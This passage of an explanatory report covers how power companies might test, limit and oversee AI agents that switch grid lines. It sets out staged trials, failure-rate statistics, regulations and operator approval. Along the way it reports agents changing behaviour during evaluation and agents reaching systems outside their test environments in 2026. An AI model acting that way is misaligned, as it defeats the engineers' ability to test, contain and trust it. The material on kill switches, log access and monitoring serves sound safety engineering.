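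The test for acting by mistake leaves a larger gap because it covers only mistakes caused by a broken component, such as a sensor or controller. It misses cases where every component is working but the AI disconnects the wrong power line.

Functional tests also depend on a known input having an expected result, but a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. The six years between tests is longer than most models stay in use. Analysis after each operation suits an AI much better, but the 120-day deadline is too long, because an agent that acts ten times a day could act 1,200 times before the first analysis was due.

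An AI might fall outside the standard, because NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one designed to detect predetermined conditions, and an agent that judges each situation afresh arguably has no such conditions. The stricter procedure could then fail to cover the AI, even though it is the riskier system.

A company can restore some certainty by freezing the model, switching off random variation in its answers and treating every new version as a new scheme, which makes the tests repeatable. Reviewers would still have no logic to read, so they would have to rely far more on testing.

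### Five stages for one line

An AI might, for example, be allowed to open one particular power line to relieve overloads elsewhere. Before any test, the company has to write down the conditions in which the AI may act. It might require that all the neighbouring lines are in service, that the state estimate is less than two minutes old and that no storm is forecast. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how road-vehicle safety engineers define such an operating domain, detect when the system has left it and then switch to a safe fallback.

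CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing AI first on simple test systems, then on realistic ones with real hardware, and only then in production. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD's ACSC wrote with agencies from four other countries, adds that operators should increase an agent's autonomy in phases and reduce it after failures. Neither set of recommendations gives pass marks, so the ones below illustrate what a company might choose.

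| Stage | Condition for moving on | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Offline study of recorded and invented grid states | No unsafe proposal in 30,000 cases | Correct the AI and repeat with new cases |
| Real relays and controllers connected to a simulator | Each command has only its intended effect, even if a data link fails halfway | A physical switch that cuts off the AI's commands |
| Live data beside the operators, without authority | A full year, with an explanation for every disagreement | Turn the AI off |
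| One line, at quiet hours, with staff watching | A year in which measured flows and voltages match the predictions | Operators close the line again |
| More lines and longer hours | The first three stages repeated for the new combinations | Return to one line or none |

The offline study must count an action as unsafe if it leaves the grid in breach of the N-1 rule, pushes a voltage out of range or overloads a neighbour's line. Some cases should contain wrong data, such as a tripped line that the model shows as in service, to test whether the AI detects the error. An AI that never opened the line would pass all these tests, so the company also needs a minimum success rate, such as resolving 90 percent of the overloads that opening the line is known to resolve.

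At the second stage, the simulator continuously calculates voltages and currents and feeds them to real relays, whose responses go back into the simulation. This can expose faults that a calculation would miss, such as a command that arrives twice or a breaker that reports it has opened when one of its three phases is stuck. The AI's requests for data might also slow down a controller, much as network traffic did at Browns Ferry.

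Having the AI propose actions while operators control the line tests it on real data, but slowly. If the line needs opening 40 times a year, a year of testing provides only 40 decisions that matter. Operators should not see the AI's proposals at first, because the proposals could influence their decisions, which would then no longer be an independent comparison. When the AI would have opened the line but the operators left it closed, nobody can observe what opening it would have done.

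The fourth stage is the first in which a mistake affects customers. Software engineers can often undo a bad change by restoring the old version, but closing the line again is a new action with its own risks. While the line is open, the voltages at its two ends can drift out of phase, and a relay may block reconnection if the difference is too large. The AI should therefore be able to open the line only when a calculation shows that operators could close it again, even after the next likely fault.

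Testing takes much more work as lines are added, because two lines may be dangerous to open together even if each is safe to open alone, and ten lines form 45 pairs. Rogers mistakenly treated success in earlier phases as evidence about a different change, and a company expanding an AI's authority could easily do the same.

The AI should also lose authority automatically. ASD's ACSC recommends restricting an agent's permissions as soon as it does something unexpected. For the line, if even one voltage differed from the prediction by more than 1 percent, the AI could go back to running without authority until engineers had explained the difference.

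### What 30,000 clean trials prove

The calculation used earlier for the FAA's 68 installations has a convenient shortcut. After a large number n of independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p still compatible with the record, at 95 percent confidence, is close to

p = 3/n

so 30,000 clean trials are needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the number to about 47,000.

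| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten real operations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |

The 40 decisions made during the year alongside the operators would rule out only a failure rate above about 7 percent. Simulation is much faster. At ten minutes a trial, 30,000 trials would take about seven months on one machine, or two days on a hundred machines.

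Simulated trials cannot reveal an error in the simulator, because every trial contains it. The real failure rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus the share of cases in which the simulator wrongly shows an action to be safe. If the simulated rate is at most 0.0001 and the simulator makes that mistake in one case in 500, the real rate could be as high as 0.0001 + 0.002, or about 1 in 480. A million more trials would reduce only the first number. To reduce the second, engineers have to compare the simulator with measurements from the real grid, especially from days when something went wrong.

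The trials also have to be independent and cover the conditions that matter. Recording the grid's state every five minutes yields 30,000 states in 104 days, which could all fall in one mild summer. Suppose the grid is under strain in 1 percent of real cases, and the AI fails in 1 percent of those and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but its failure rate under strain, when a mistake could start a blackout, is 1 in 100. Showing that an AI fails only once in 10,000 cases under strain would take 30,000 trials under strain.

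The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves in use as it did in the test. ASD's ACSC warns that agents based on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A company can reduce this risk by sending the AI the same inputs whether or not it has authority to act, and by placing the switch that blocks its commands where the AI cannot read it. An agent may still notice that a power line stays closed after it commands the line to open.

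Al-Refai and colleagues want graded certification for AI agents, like that used in aviation, with the most evidence required for the most dangerous functions. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic system failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, proving that through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers therefore also rely on duplicate systems, strict development rules and software inspection. Much less of a learned model can be inspected, so a company would have to work harder to ensure that the system can survive the AI's mistakes.

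### Making mistakes survivable

Engineers can adapt the approval procedure for remedial action schemes by assuming that the AI does the most harmful thing its permissions allow, rather than that a component breaks. If the grid survives, the company can accept a higher failure rate, because each failure does little harm. Engineers have only two positions to check if the AI controls one line, open and closed, but 1,024 combinations if it controls ten, and they must check each one together with the possible loss of other equipment.

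An AI needs a limit on how often it can issue commands as well as on the size of each one. With a limit of 50 MW per command, an AI that controls enough batteries could still add up to 3,000 MW of output in an hour by issuing one command a minute. Ten agents with a limit of 50 MW each can change output by 500 MW at once, so they also need a shared limit.

Relays and other safety systems should stay outside the AI's control, because they have to contain its errors. ASD's ACSC also advises that agents should have no power to change their own permissions and no write access to logs. It recommends new credentials for each high-impact action and warns about systems that check permission only once, at start-up. On a grid, permission to open a line should expire within minutes, because the calculation behind it goes out of date. In 2006, the Ems line was opened at a different hour from the one approved.

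The company needs a way to stop the AI and repair the damage without relying on the network the AI is changing. Rogers learned this in 2022, when its engineers could not reach their own routers. The stop switch should also work when the main data links are down, and staff should test it as often as they test the AI.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to set performance limits at which a plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control. This works only if people can still run the plant without the AI. A control room with 60 operators could have a different team of five practise this each month, so each operator would practise once a year. It is not known whether once a year is enough, but the company could find out by measuring how well the teams do.

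In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments, so engineers have to verify a test environment's isolation separately before they rely on it. For a test bench with real relays, that includes confirming that no cable or radio link connects it to a live substation.

### Which rules are binding

The two sets of government guidance are voluntary. CISA and its partners published the first, on AI in operational technology, in December 2025. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They also point out that current AI standards mostly concern office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

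The second set concerns agents and appeared on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026). The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Opening a high-voltage line is neither, so a company that followed this advice would not yet give that job to an agent. But the document also describes how to increase an agent's autonomy step by step. In July, ASD (2026) partly resolved this tension by advising organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding. In August, after an incident involving an agent, ASD (2026) again advised people to review and approve what agents do. None of the agencies has stated what evidence would justify moving from low-risk tasks to tasks such as switching a line.

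| Rules | Whom they bind | Effect on an AI that opens a line |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-012-2 | US owners of remedial action schemes | Outside approval before use, if the AI counts as a scheme |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology | Nobody | Advice to keep a person involved and a fallback ready |
| Guidance on AI agents | Nobody | Advice not to use an agent for this yet |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users in the EU, from December 2027 | Duties on risk, records and oversight, if the AI is a safety component |

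Voluntary advice can still have legal consequences. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell expects compliance demands to grow and recommends that companies keep records of how they have reduced their risks. The firm sells that kind of advice, but its prediction is plausible, because a court or regulator investigating a blackout could ask why a company ignored the warnings of six government agencies.

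The EU AI Act is the only one of the four that is both binding and written for AI. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in critical digital infrastructure. Providers of such systems must manage risks, document the design, keep automatic records and make human oversight possible. Companies that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

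Much depends on what counts as a safety component. The act's introductory text describes these as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI that opens a power line to prevent an overload could qualify, while one that opens the same line to reduce energy losses might not, even though either action could cause the same blackout.

The act is more accommodating to learning systems than PRC-012-2. If a provider describes in advance how its system will change as it learns, those changes need no new assessment. Providers of most infrastructure systems also carry out the assessment themselves, whereas an American scheme needs an outside coordinator's approval. A European company could therefore comply with the act without an independent check of what its AI might do to a neighbour's grid, though separate grid rules may require one.

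### Should a person approve each command?

ASD's ACSC wants a person to approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse, and wants the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. The EU act also requires that people be able to override or stop a high-risk system. Many engineers question how much protection this provides.

One objection to requiring human approval is that it takes too long. In Germany in 2006, 14 circuits tripped in 14 seconds, and in Spain in 2025 the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large trip. No one could have read and approved a proposal in that time. In both sets of guidance, the agencies acknowledge that AI agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that problems can grow before operators notice.

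Another objection is that people come to trust a machine that is usually right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 1999, in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, by giving students a simulated flying task. Students with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed more of the events it failed to report than students without one, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Trained grid operators might do better, but they would also face a duller task. If an AI makes 20 proposals a day and one in 1,000 is bad, an operator sees a bad one about every 50 days.

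The case for keeping operator approval is that even a mediocre check is worth having if it catches errors that the other checks miss. Suppose one in 20,000 commands that pass the gate is dangerous, and an operator catches half of those. Dangerous commands then reach the equipment at a rate of one in 40,000, and removing the operator would double that rate.

Operators can do that when they have evidence the software lacks. In 2003, a neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy about a line that had tripped, and in 2006 RWE phoned E.ON Netz with the correct relay setting. Neither control room made good use of the call, so better information does not guarantee that a person will act correctly. But an AI connected only to the state estimate would not have received the call. The benefit is smaller if the operator sees only the same estimate, because the operator and the AI will then tend to make the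 same mistake. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that taking part in decisions keeps people trained for emergencies.

The objection about speed is weaker for language models because these agents are slow too, typically needing six to twelve minutes in the dynamic studies. Anything that has to happen within seconds should be left to relays and remedial action schemes, where people approve the logic in advance rather than each operation. When there are ten minutes or more to spare, an operator usually has time to check a proposal, provided the company allows for it.

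It is harder to decide whether an AI should wait for approval when there are only minutes to act. In 2006 the operators at E.ON Netz had about two minutes after RWE's last call, and a fast learned controller like those that won the grid competitions could have proposed an action in that time. The line might have been lost while the controller waited for approval, but without approval it might have repeated the dispatchers' mistake. A company could approve a short list of actions at the start of each shift, after checking them against the day's grid, and let the AI choose from the list while operators keep a veto. This preserves some human judgement, but people would have to exercise it before they know exactly what will go wrong.

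A company can also test whether approval works by occasionally inserting a proposal it knows to be wrong and blocking it from reaching the equipment. If operators caught 60 of these in a row, the company could conclude by the 3/n rule that they miss fewer than 5 percent of such mistakes. At 20 proposals a day, with one in 100 planted, this would take about ten months. The planted mistakes would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. If operators caught only a third of them, the company would have to set the AI's limits as if nobody were checking.
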